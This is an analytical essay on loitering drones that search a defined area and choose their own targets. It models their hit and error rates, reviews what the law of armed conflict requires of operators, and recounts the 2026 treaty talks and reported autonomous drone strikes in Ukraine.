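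The order in which a weapon searches the box also affects its chance of hitting the target. Kish and colleagues also consider a weapon that spirals outwards from a target's reported position, which is known with some error. Suppose there is an even chance that a stationary tank lies within about 600 metres of that point, and that greater distances are increasingly unlikely. The weapon then hits the tank about 93 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent if the tank could be anywhere in the same 20 km² box. The hit rate is higher because the operator knows more about where the tank is and the search path is based on that knowledge.

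### When the box holds several tanks

Jacques finds that the error rate matters much less when any of several targets will do. If all six tanks in Case 2 are still in the box, hidden in separate places, the same calculation gives an 87 per cent chance that the drone hits one of them. If only one remains, the chance is 63 per cent. If all six have left, any strike is a mistake, and the chance of a strike is also 63 per cent. The operator sends the same drone into the same box in all three situations and may not know which one it will meet.

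Which objects count as wrong depends on what the operator wanted. Jacques points out that if the aim is to find one specific target among others, the others add to the number of false targets. An enemy tank from another unit is a good target for the operator in Case 3 but a wrong object for an operator who is after the reported formation. If such tanks are as common as the objects that fool the sensor, η doubles to 0.1. The chance of hitting one particular tank in the 20 km² box then drops from 63 to 43 per cent, even though the drone makes no more recognition errors.

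### What a longer time window adds

The area a drone can search is the width of the strip its sensor scans multiplied by its speed and its search time. A drone that scans a strip 500 metres wide at 80 km/h covers 20 km² in 30 minutes, so in 15 minutes it could search only half of a 20 km² box.

If one real tank is somewhere in the 20 km², shortening the window this way lowers the chance of a wrong strike only from 37 per cent to 30, while lowering the chance of hitting the tank from 63 per cent to 39. In the remaining cases the drone finds nothing. Ending the search early does not give the operator the benefit of a small box, because the tank could still be anywhere in the full box.

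The formulas leave out movement, which makes a short window more valuable. If a road runs for 5 km across the box and carries 60 lorries an hour at 50 km/h, each lorry takes six minutes to cross, so about six are in the box at any moment. Over a five-minute window, 11 different lorries use the road, and over 30 minutes, 36 do. If the drone saw every lorry and mistook one in a hundred for a tank, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 10 per cent over five minutes and 30 per cent over 30 minutes. A real drone would miss many lorries while it searched elsewhere, so these invented figures are upper limits. But a longer window still puts more vehicles at risk in a box of the same size.

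The operator's checks also go out of date. Scout drone footage of an empty road at launch is poor evidence of who will be on it 25 minutes later. SIPRI lists a loitering time of 10 minutes for the American Switchblade and nine hours for Israel's Harpy NG, which is long enough for a night-time curfew to end and the morning traffic to begin. The Harpy NG targets radars, which few civilian vehicles carry, but a drone designed to attack tanks with the same endurance would encounter far more civilian vehicles that resemble its targets.

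Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on these weapons, observes in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) that a search over land combines uncertainty about when and where force will be used with a large number and variety of civilians and objects on the ground. The report gives this as the reason many loitering munitions reportedly need an operator's approval before they strike.

### What the formulas leave out

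Civilians gather in villages, at markets and along roads. If a 20 km² box contained one wrong object on average, but such objects came in groups of five, only about 18 per cent of boxes would contain any, compared with 63 per cent if the objects were scattered singly. In a box that did contain a group, the drone would be much more likely to attack one of its members. A district-wide average can therefore lead an operator to overestimate or underestimate the risk in a particular box. Finding out where the village is and excluding it may reduce the risk to civilians more than trimming the edges of the box.

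An enemy who parks inflatable decoys near real tanks raises η where the drone is likely to search. The formulas treat a strike on a decoy and a strike on a school bus as equal errors, although the first wastes a drone and the second kills children. They also count a hit on a real tank as a success regardless of what happens to people standing beside it.

Recognition errors are also not independent of one another. A certain shape of barn roof or model of tractor might fool every drone in a batch. In an example from Jacques, a weapon mistakes 10 per cent of the non-targets it meets for targets, but some kinds of object are more confusing than others. If one weapon has mistaken a particular object for a target, a second has a 14.5 per cent chance of making the same mistake. If the first was not fooled, the second's chance is 9.5 per cent.

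This weakens one possible safeguard, requiring two weapons to agree before either attacks. In a simulation by Jacques with a high error rate of 0.05 per square kilometre, agreement raised the chance of destroying the target from 20 per cent to 49. When the error rate was a tenth of that, agreement slightly reduced the chance, from 72 per cent to 70, because the weapons more often failed to agree on a real target. Jacques assumed that the two weapons made mistakes independently, so agreement would help less if both mistook the same barn roof for a target.

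### LOCAAS

The US military once came close to having a weapon much like the drone in Case 3. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small jet-powered munition with a laser radar. Work says the military developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to find ballistic missile launchers, whose crews would fire, drive off and hide. LOCAAS could fly out 70 miles (113 km), search a kill box of 62 square miles (160 km²) and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. It could search a larger area if the box was closer, because it had more fuel left.

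Other accounts give smaller areas. *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, a 1999 programme description from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists 33 square nautical miles (113 km²) and an expected endurance of 30 minutes. FAS also published design goals of 50 km² for each munition and a "low false target attack rate". With the invented rate of 0.05, the chance of hitting a single real target would be 37 per cent over 50 km² and 12.5 per cent over 160 km².

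The designers presumably hoped for a far better rate. At 0.001, the lowest rate Jacques plots, the chance over 160 km² rises to 92 per cent. A launcher in open desert is the kind of target for which he expects few false attacks. Even at 0.001, a LOCAAS sent into a box with no launcher would have about a 15 per cent chance of attacking something else.

LOCAAS passed its tests but never entered service. According to Work, the Pentagon's leaders worried that it would attack things nobody meant it to hit, and their worry grew with the size of its search area and the length of its mission. The formulas predict that the risk would grow in the same way, but Work gives no error rate, so we cannot tell how large a risk the leaders had in mind.

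The 2012 directive cannot have been the reason for the cancellation, because SIPRI dates the programme from 1990 to 2007. The requirement he quotes to explain the decision, that weapons finish their engagements in the time commanders intend, may still reflect a worry that was already present when the programme was cancelled. His account is also incomplete, since SIPRI mentions technical problems and cost as well as controversy over autonomous targeting, and says the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

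A data link would have let an operator confirm each target. Work accepts that this could have solved the problem but says it would have added cost and given the enemy something new to attack. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that the weapon's future might depend on adding a person to the loop, even though it had become the Air Force's top priority in armament development. The programme did try this, and Air & Space Forces Magazine later carried Lockheed Martin's report of a successful flight in Florida in which the weapon, with an operator in the loop, searched a planned area and reported the targets it found.

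At least one weapon that searches an area without an operator did enter service. SIPRI describes the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile that was operational in 2017, as receiving a target area instead of a specific target. It looks only for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Before launch, the operator has to judge whether the area contains civilians or friendly troops. Brimstone cannot loiter for half an hour, so the situation has less time to change after the operator makes that judgement.

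### Foreseeing a strike and selecting its target

Work calls autonomous weapons like TASM and LOCAAS "bounded search weapons", his own term rather than the directive's. He treats limits on area and duration as ways to make an autonomous weapon less risky. A LOCAAS confined to 2 km² would have been much safer than one searching 160 km², but it would still have been choosing its own target if nobody had picked out a launcher beforehand.

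TASM fits this category less well, because the crew that fired it had a particular ship in mind. It was arguably semi-autonomous, like a homing missile that locks on after launch, if the crew's procedures kept other ships out of its acquisition basket. That might have been possible over a few square kilometres of open sea, but over 2,650 km² the crew would have had little idea which ship the missile would meet first. The size of the area matters here because a large search could lead the missile to hit a different ship from the one the crew had selected. In Case 3 nobody has selected a particular target, so a smaller box can't make the weapon more likely to hit the chosen one.

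An operator may also be able to predict what kind of object the drone will hit without knowing which one. If six tanks are hidden in the 20 km² box, the operator can be 87 per cent sure that the drone will hit a tank, but only about 15 per cent sure that it will hit any particular one. The first figure is relevant if selecting a target means choosing the kind of object to hit, and the second if it means choosing a particular object. A smaller box or a lower error rate makes the operator's predictions more accurate but doesn't settle which definition of selection is right.

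A person can predict with near certainty which vehicle a drone will hit without having selected it. In Case 1, a staff officer who watches the operator prepare the attack can predict which tank the drone will hit with 99 per cent confidence, based on the invented figures. The operator can't predict it any better, but only the operator picked out the tank and sent the drone after it.

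## What the law requires of the person who sets the box

An operator who can predict what a drone will hit has met part of what the law of armed conflict requires, whether or not they selected the target. The operator must also verify that the target is a military objective, weigh the expected civilian harm and be ready to cancel the attack. Lawyers disagree about how much of this an operator can do before launch, when perhaps no one knows which vehicle the drone will find.

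### When the attack begins

Most of these duties apply to an "attack", which the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as an act of violence against the adversary. A soldier who fires at a tank attacks it at that moment. With a search-box drone, half an hour may pass between the operator's last input and the explosion, so it is unclear whether the attack begins when the operator activates the drone or only when the drone finds a match. If a weapon can strike several times, it is also unclear whether the strikes count as one attack or several.

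The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. It argues that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful, and that they must decide before activation because an autonomous weapon needs no human input afterward. It also points to the 1996 protocol on landmines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply when a soldier lays the mine, not when a vehicle drives over it.

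Governments wrote that protocol for mines and similar devices, so the comparison shows that this timing can work, but not that the law requires it for drones. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ. Sari notes other possible starting points, such as the moment when the weapon identifies a potential target or selects one.

If the ICRC is right, the operator in Case 3 must judge at launch every strike the drone could make, anywhere in the 20 square kilometres and at any point in the 30 minutes. The operator must also allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. If a school in the box closes at noon and the window runs from 11.45 to 12.15, they must consider a road full of children as well as the empty road on the screen. If they launch ten drones together and nine lawfully hit tanks, that does not excuse the tenth hitting a bus if they should have foreseen that strike.

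### The limits the ICRC wants

An operator can judge every possible strike only if few different things can happen in the box. The ICRC therefore wants a new treaty to restrict the autonomous weapons that it would not ban outright:

- The weapons could attack only military objectives by nature.
- Users would have to limit the area, duration and scale of each operation, including the number of strikes.
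- Users could deploy the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Where this is not feasible, the weapon would need a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism.

The ICRC gives no figures for these limits, whether in square kilometres, minutes or numbers of strikes. The latest edition of its paper adds an executive summary and what it calls editorial updates to the October 2025 text, so the ICRC's legal position appears unchanged.

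Leaving out figures makes sense, because area alone does not determine the risk. But it makes the limits on area and time hard to enforce, since a commander could call almost any box "limited". The rule about civilians is easier to check. A box containing an inhabited village would presumably break that rule unless the operator excluded the village and a margin around it wide enough to protect people from blast and fragments.

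Restricting target types also makes it easier to judge a strike in advance. An enemy tank that is a military objective at launch will almost certainly still be one 30 minutes later, but a lorry that soldiers have borrowed stops being one when they finish with it. Even a tank is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time, and destroying one that burnt out last week offers none. An operator who knows of wrecks in the box therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to keep the drone away from them.

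A person's legal status can change within seconds, for example when a soldier surrenders or is badly wounded. The ICRC points out that a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises their hands may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. It therefore supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ban would not cover a drone that targets tanks, even though a strike may kill the crew, because the drone responds to the vehicle.

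### Verifying the object that the drone hits

Sari agrees that people remain bound by the law when they use an autonomous weapon, but he argues that they cannot finish target verification at activation. He divides the duty into four elements:

1. **Information gathering** means finding out what an object is and what is happening around it.
2. **Reliability assessment** means deciding how far to trust that information, given its age and source and the chance of enemy deception.
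3. **Legal characterisation** means deciding whether the object is a military objective that the law allows people to attack.
4. **Individuation** means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other three elements concern.

At launch in Case 3, the operator can establish that enemy tanks as a class are military objectives but cannot individuate a target, because there is no particular object yet to confirm.

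Sari's main evidence is the wording of the treaty, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked" and does not mention categories. He finds the same focus on particular objects in drafts going back to 1958. Court judgments support him too. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because they took place in a certain kind of zone, and insisted on examining particular incidents. By the same reasoning, an operator could not justify a strike merely by showing that the box lay in an area full of enemy armour.

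This creates a difficulty for the ICRC, which would permit some weapons that select their own targets. If machines may never make legal assessments, and somebody must assess the actual object, no such weapon could comply with the law. Sari would drop the absolute rule against delegation. He argues that the duty falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but that nothing in the treaty stops them from using a machine to carry out parts of that duty.

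An operator may also be able to verify a target by establishing what the whole box contains. A ticket inspector who checks everyone at a station's only gate knows that every passenger on the platform has a ticket without checking them again. Similarly, an operator with good evidence that a sealed-off stretch of desert contains enemy tanks and nothing else that could trigger the drone has arguably verified whichever tank the drone hits. Sari would reply that nobody has confirmed the particular object, but the duty is to do everything feasible, not to reach certainty, and a second look at the tank would add little. This defence fails if other vehicles can enter the box during the window, as they usually can in Case 3.

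If a drone does part of the verification, its users must decide how close a match it needs before it strikes. Armed forces differ on how much doubt is acceptable. Sari reports that Norway allows an attack if the object is more likely than not a lawful target, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. He thinks no fixed threshold can be right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would do.

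A threshold in the software is also not enough on its own, because the chance that a match is really a tank depends on what else is in the box. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone recognises 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a tank. If it examines one tank and 20 lorries, about 82 per cent of its matches will on average be tanks. With 200 lorries, only 31 per cent will be, which falls short of even the Norwegian standard. The drone would register an equally good match in both cases, so the operator must find out how much traffic the box contains.

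### Two weapons and a lost link

Sari applies his four elements to the radar-hunting Harpy and to his imagined, more autonomous version of the SPICE-250 bomb.

| Element | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People supply a library of radar signals, and the weapon detects emissions | People build the target profiles, and the weapon finds vehicles with its camera |
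| Reliability assessment | People set the required match, and the weapon compares signals | People set the required match, and the weapon compares visual features |
| Legal characterisation | People | People, unless the weapon changes its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon, immediately before it dives | The weapon, which must also keep track of the chosen vehicle |

Sari says that if the SPICE-type weapon adjusted its own profiles, it would be harder to distinguish applying a legal classification from making a new one. The ICRC takes a stricter view and considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful under existing law, if machine learning changes how it works after activation in ways its user cannot foresee.

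Suppose jamming cuts the radio link five minutes after launch. On Sari's account, the rest of the verification must still be completed, but only the weapon can now do it. The Harpy can compare radar signals without help. The SPICE-type weapon and the tank-hunting drone would have to identify vehicles by their outward features, and nobody could correct a mistake.

A match by either weapon does not establish that an attack would be proportionate, because even a correctly identified radar may stand beside a block of flats. Sari thinks the proportionality rule applies only once the actual target is known, and he describes three ways to comply with it after activation. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who decides, it can assess proportionality itself, or engineers can program it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

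A drone that has lost its link can't ask a person, and Sari doubts that AI can yet make the judgement. The remaining option is to program the drone to break off its attack. It would then have to abandon many attacks on tanks near houses, and it would protect only the civilians it could detect, which might not include a family in a cellar.

By the ICRC's reasoning, an operator who expects jamming must assume at launch that nobody will be able to stop the drone, and must judge the whole window on that basis. A self-destruct timer would limit the danger but would not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. If it is feasible to use a weapon that a person can stop, the ICRC says the law may require the operator to use it.

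### The rules applied to the three cases

In Case 1 the operator has verified one tank, and the check stays current for as long as somebody watches the tank. In Case 2 a scout verified six tanks, but that was 20 minutes ago. Sari points out that the Danish and Norwegian military manuals require up-to-date intelligence even for targets on an approved list, so the operator should get a new sighting if feasible. In Case 3 the operator has verified only a class of target.

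An ICRC example applies to all three cases, though Case 1 should pass its test most easily. The ICRC considers an attack on troop carriers indiscriminate if the person who activates the weapon could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or does not know what else might trigger it. Suppose the box in Case 3 holds, on average, one civilian lorry that the drone would misidentify as a tank. If the box holds no tank, the drone will more likely than not strike a lorry. An operator who should have known this would have launched an indiscriminate attack, even if the drone happened to find a tank.

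To assess proportionality, the operator in Case 1 can inspect the ground around the tank. The operator in Case 3 has to consider every place in the box where a tank might be, and an average could hide the danger at one of them. If there are ten possible hiding places, nine of them deserted and one beside a cellar where 40 people are sheltering, a strike would endanger four people on average. But the ICRC requires every possible strike to be lawful, including the one beside the cellar. If killing 40 people would be excessive, the operator must exclude that place or not launch.

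The military advantage can also differ between cases. The ICRC says attackers may in some circumstances assess several strikes together, for example when they aim to destroy a single composite objective such as an air-defence system. The six tanks in Case 2 might count as one such objective because they are in one formation. The unrelated tanks in Case 3 would not, so the attacker would have to weigh each strike separately.

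The duty to cancel or suspend an attack depends on somebody learning that something is wrong. If children run up to the tank in Case 1, a person watching through the scout drone can see them and, if the link works, call off the strike. If the formation in Case 2 leaves the box, the attack has lost its purpose, and anything the drone finds is more likely to be the wrong object. The operator should recall the drone unless they have good grounds to launch a new attack on whatever remains. In Case 3 nobody is watching a particular tank, so nobody may notice a problem until after the strike.

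A live picture of each candidate would reduce that risk. Sari argues that if a person can feasibly verify a target more reliably than a machine, then, other things being equal, the duty requires the person to do it. An operator with a working link and enough time could not leave the check to the drone. Sari would let a machine verify the target alone if waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage, the machine could meet the required standard, and the likely harm to civilians did not outweigh the benefit.

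### Lawful attacks and human selection

A strike in Case 3 can be lawful even though nobody selected the tank. Suppose the box covers an evacuated plain, the window is short and tests show that the drone can tell working enemy tanks from everything else there. The operator then has good reason to expect that any strike will hit a military objective without excessive civilian harm. No rule on distinction, proportionality or precautions expressly requires a person to have had that particular tank in mind. The ICRC and Sari both accept that some weapons that select their own targets can comply with the law, but they disagree about how.

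Human selection does not make a strike lawful either. In 2005 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave judgment in the case of Pavle Strugar on the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, a target chosen by people. According to Sari, the judges looked for credible intelligence that supported treating the target as military and found none. The operator in Case 1 could also act unlawfully by attacking a real tank while a crowd of refugees was walking past.

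Selection affects how an operator can carry out their legal duties. An operator who has picked out one tank can check that tank and its surroundings, while one who has chosen only a class of target must rely on what they know about the whole box, on the drone's ability to recognise targets and on any chance to intervene. The law may therefore permit much less in Case 3, but this is because these duties are harder to meet, not because a rule requires a human to select every target.

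### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose the drone in Case 3 destroys a bus inside the box. A commander approved the mission, an operator entered the settings, and engineers built the target profile years earlier. The ICRC holds that people remain accountable for the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out, but it leaves aside the problems of enforcing that accountability. The Geneva expert group's June draft, which Sari quotes, similarly provides that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines" and extends this principle to a weapon's whole life cycle. Neither text explains how to divide the blame between the commander, the operator and the engineers.

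The commander is the most obvious person to hold responsible for a bad plan, such as a 30-minute search of a district with heavy bus traffic. The operator is more likely to be at fault if they typed the wrong coordinates or ignored a live picture of the bus. Sari cites the British military manual, which places the duty of precaution on anyone with discretion over how the attack is carried out, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier. An operator who chooses the box and window clearly has such discretion, while one who copies them from an order has much less but may still be the only person able to abort the attack.

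The rules apply less clearly to developers. The duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and an engineer who set the drone's match threshold two years earlier did neither. Yet that threshold may be why the drone hit the bus. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol must review the legality of new weapons, and the ICRC says they must repeat the review if a modification changes how the weapon selects targets. If reviewers knew that the profile confused buses with troop carriers and approved it anyway, much of the responsibility lies with them and their government. If the developer hid the test results, the developer is more to blame than a commander who reasonably relied on the drone.

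It is also possible that nobody broke the law. Commanders must make every feasible effort to verify targets, so one with recent intelligence, a well-tested drone and a short time window might meet that duty and still kill the passengers on a bus. Criminal liability is narrower still. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally, and an honest mistake about what a drone would recognise would rarely qualify.

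The operator and commander are responsible for releasing a drone that they knew would find its own target, even though the drone selected the bus. Similarly, a person who lets a guard dog loose in a crowded park is responsible for doing so, even though the dog chose whom to bite. Investigators can judge the decision to release the drone more fairly if they have a record of the box, the window, the exclusions and what each person knew about the traffic.

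### The treaty talks in late 2026

Governments could replace some of these case-by-case judgements with fixed rules, but in 2026 they did not agree on any binding limits on how large an area a drone may search or for how long. The expert group's September report seemed to bring such rules closer. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but said it was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. By then, more than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

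The decision fell to a review conference of the UN weapons convention, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Its member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons.

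*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the last night. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, and part of what he describes took place behind closed doors. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

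The removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" from the expert group's instructions matters for search boxes, because limits on area, time and target type would be restrictions. The group may still propose such limits. It has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

Jurist reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks governments that want a treaty will now have to pursue one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. They could then agree on limits without Russian or American consent, but those limits would not bind either country's drone operators unless its government joined the treaty.

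## What loitering drones in Ukraine show

There are no binding limits on search boxes, so the armies fighting in Ukraine decide for themselves how much of an attack to leave to a drone. Drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. In a typical mission, a person still picks the target. Reports of drones that find their own targets come mainly from people who have taken wrecked drones apart, one manufacturer and Ukrainian officials. These sources can often establish what a drone carried or hit, but seldom what its operator told it to look for.

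### When the operator locks on

According to CSIS, a single strike by a first-person-view drone involves three to six people. A pilot steers the drone by watching its camera feed, someone else monitors sensors and jamming, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack.

Software usually takes over only at the end of an attack. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes this process on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks on to a target in the camera image, and the onboard computer then tracks that patch of the image by its contrast and movement and corrects the flight path. If jamming cuts the link, the drone completes the attack alone. The software does not identify whether the object is a tank or a tractor. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in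 September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more expensive Lancets. In this kind of strike, the drone homes in on a locked target that the operator has clearly selected.

The drone can still lose the target the operator selected and hit something nobody selected. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

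Manufacturers' claims about these functions need checking. ZALA reported that its Lancet drone had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, which suggested that software could guide the Lancet through a difficult final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering to the end. A Lancet operator made a more modest claim in an interview, saying he could switch on a feature called "Ira" in the final approach, which then "takes over and does the job". In his account, a person chooses the target and then hands over the steering.

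### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kg. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, said in a technical description published on 9 June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the drone's first known combat use to February 2025, in the Sumy region. By mid-May Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert known as "Flash" who has inspected recovered V2Us.

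Those wrecks contained a camera, a 128-gigabyte drive that may hold images of the terrain for navigation, and a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software. These parts show that the V2U could pick out targets. Whether it does so reliably depends on its training, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

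The software is more informative, but knowing what a drone can recognise does not reveal its instructions for a particular flight. CSIS reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a widely available network for detecting objects in images. An army could use the same network to attack any lorry in an area or to find a specific lorry that an operator had already marked.

Long War Journal says an operator could fly the V2U by hand over a mobile phone network, using a router and a Ukrainian SIM card. CSIS found that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for this kind of connection, but those from October and November had no external communications. If CSIS is right, nobody could steer or recall the later drones after launch. They either found their targets themselves or carried instructions about a target somebody had already chosen, such as fixed coordinates.

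These dates weaken the best-known account of a V2U choosing its own targets. Beskrestnov reported that seven of the drones attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region in May 2025. They had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, and they formed a circle before diving. CSIS treats the incident as autonomous target selection and adds that the drones had left a preplanned mission. But V2Us intercepted a month or two later still had modems, so an operator might have spotted the vehicles on a screen and ordered the attack. People on the ground who saw the drones circle and dive could not have told whether anyone was steering them.

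CSIS suggests that the V2Us recognise one another by the colours painted on their wings and so coordinate without radio, but it calls this an inference. Even if it is correct, flying in formation is a separate ability from choosing a target.

CSIS also appears to contradict itself. *Defining Autonomy* says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", then calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and says Russia is already fielding such systems. Part of the conflict comes from CSIS's strict definition of genuine autonomy, which requires a drone to receive a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. A drone that follows a preset route and then picks a lorry to hit would not meet that definition, but it would still have selected its target. "Fully autonomous" is therefore a poor label, though the claim about target selection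 may be right. The summary of CSIS's longer study of Russia says that Russia is "likely" fielding a fully autonomous system, but the introduction omits "likely".

If the HUR is right, the V2U belongs with Case 3, since the drone singles out the object it hits. There is fairly good evidence that later models fly without an operator, but the evidence that they choose between possible targets is weaker, because it is mostly a statement by one side in the war and parts consistent with it. Neither CSIS nor Long War Journal describes a search box or a time limit. If the drones at Velykyi Burluk did leave their mission to attack a market, either the box was very large or nothing kept them inside it.

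Later reporting has not removed this uncertainty. AIN's *Autonomous Long-Range Weapons of the Russian Federation*, a Ukrainian-language investigation from November 2026 with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, states as fact that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock on automatically and continue after losing their link. It attributes its claims about weapons that search for and choose their own targets to Ukrainian intelligence, as earlier accounts did.

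### The quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

The clearest description of a search-box attack in this war comes from the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who told *New Scientist* in June 2026 about a test around two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without human input.

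There was no video feed and no connection to the drones. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Wilkins quotes him in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* as saying that whatever the drones found "in this particular area will be dead".

The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, although Wilkins's title uses the word "confirmed". The articles about it repeat one interview with Kokhanovskyy, so they don't corroborate each other. He also has a commercial interest. According to an earlier article in Small Wars Journal, he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. On the other hand, the test he described seems to conflict with his government's stated policy, and a defence supplier would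 have reason not to invent such a test.

Piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Such a flight can show that people died and a truck was destroyed, but it cannot by itself show which weapon was responsible, because other weapons were in use along the same front. The soldiers and truck also account for at most three of the ten drones, unless several drones struck the same target.

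If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the operators decided less than the operator in Case 3 does, because they chose an area but apparently no target class. Selecting means choosing some things over others, so an instruction to kill everything in the area doesn't select targets, though a defender of the human view might say it selects all of them. In practice, "everything" meant whatever the software could distinguish from trees and ruins, so its training determined who was at risk.

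Craig S. Smith describes the operator's role similarly in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. The human no longer decides whether to attack a specific person or vehicle, but decides that anything the machine identifies "inside this box may be attacked". On this account, the operator permits the attack and the machine selects the target. The reported victims also included soldiers on foot, and the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, however small the box.

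### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. *The New York Times* investigated the attack in August. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) summarised the findings and reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

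Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a more detailed summary, lists the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found cameras and Jetson Orin computers in the wrecks but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer held unencrypted images of the terrain along the route and unencrypted code that, according to the Ukrainian experts, showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

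This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the V2U attack on Velykyi Burluk because it covers the drones' radio silence as well as their software. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Readers have to rely on what Ukrainian officials and experts say about that drone. Their account is more plausible because, three days before the attack, the Ukrainian-language article *Russia Is Using Autonomous Molniya Drones with AI on a Mass Scale in Zaporizhzhia* (Kostenko, 2026) relayed a warning from Beskrestnov about these drones in the same city.

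Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and then choose something there to hit, such as a propane tank. If the station was the target, a person selected it and the drone chose only where to strike it, but if the propane tank was the target, the drone selected it. Either way, a person had apparently made the decision that most needed a legal justification, which was to attack a petrol station in a city, even though such attacks, according to Semafor's summary, leave machines to determine what counts as a legitimate target.

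That makes the attack closer to Case 1 than to Case 3, with a building in place of an observed tank. The comparison holds only if the drone reaches the right place. Software that recognises propane tanks would presumably also recognise one behind a house three streets away, so the drone needed accurate navigation to hit the station the operator had chosen.

The drone hit neither. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by. The three people died because the drone flew badly, and no account suggests that its software had chosen them as targets. A person watching the camera might have steered around the building or called off the attack.

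### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia in an operation called Spiderweb. According to Just Security, the drones could correct their course after losing the radio link, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate automatically on impact. Operators still chose the final target groups by hand on their screens.

The drones therefore had several of the abilities that observers cite as evidence of the V2U's autonomy, but people selected the targets. This was easier because the targets were parked aircraft, which do not move to cover while a drone is on its way, and because few civilian objects resemble a bomber on a military airfield.

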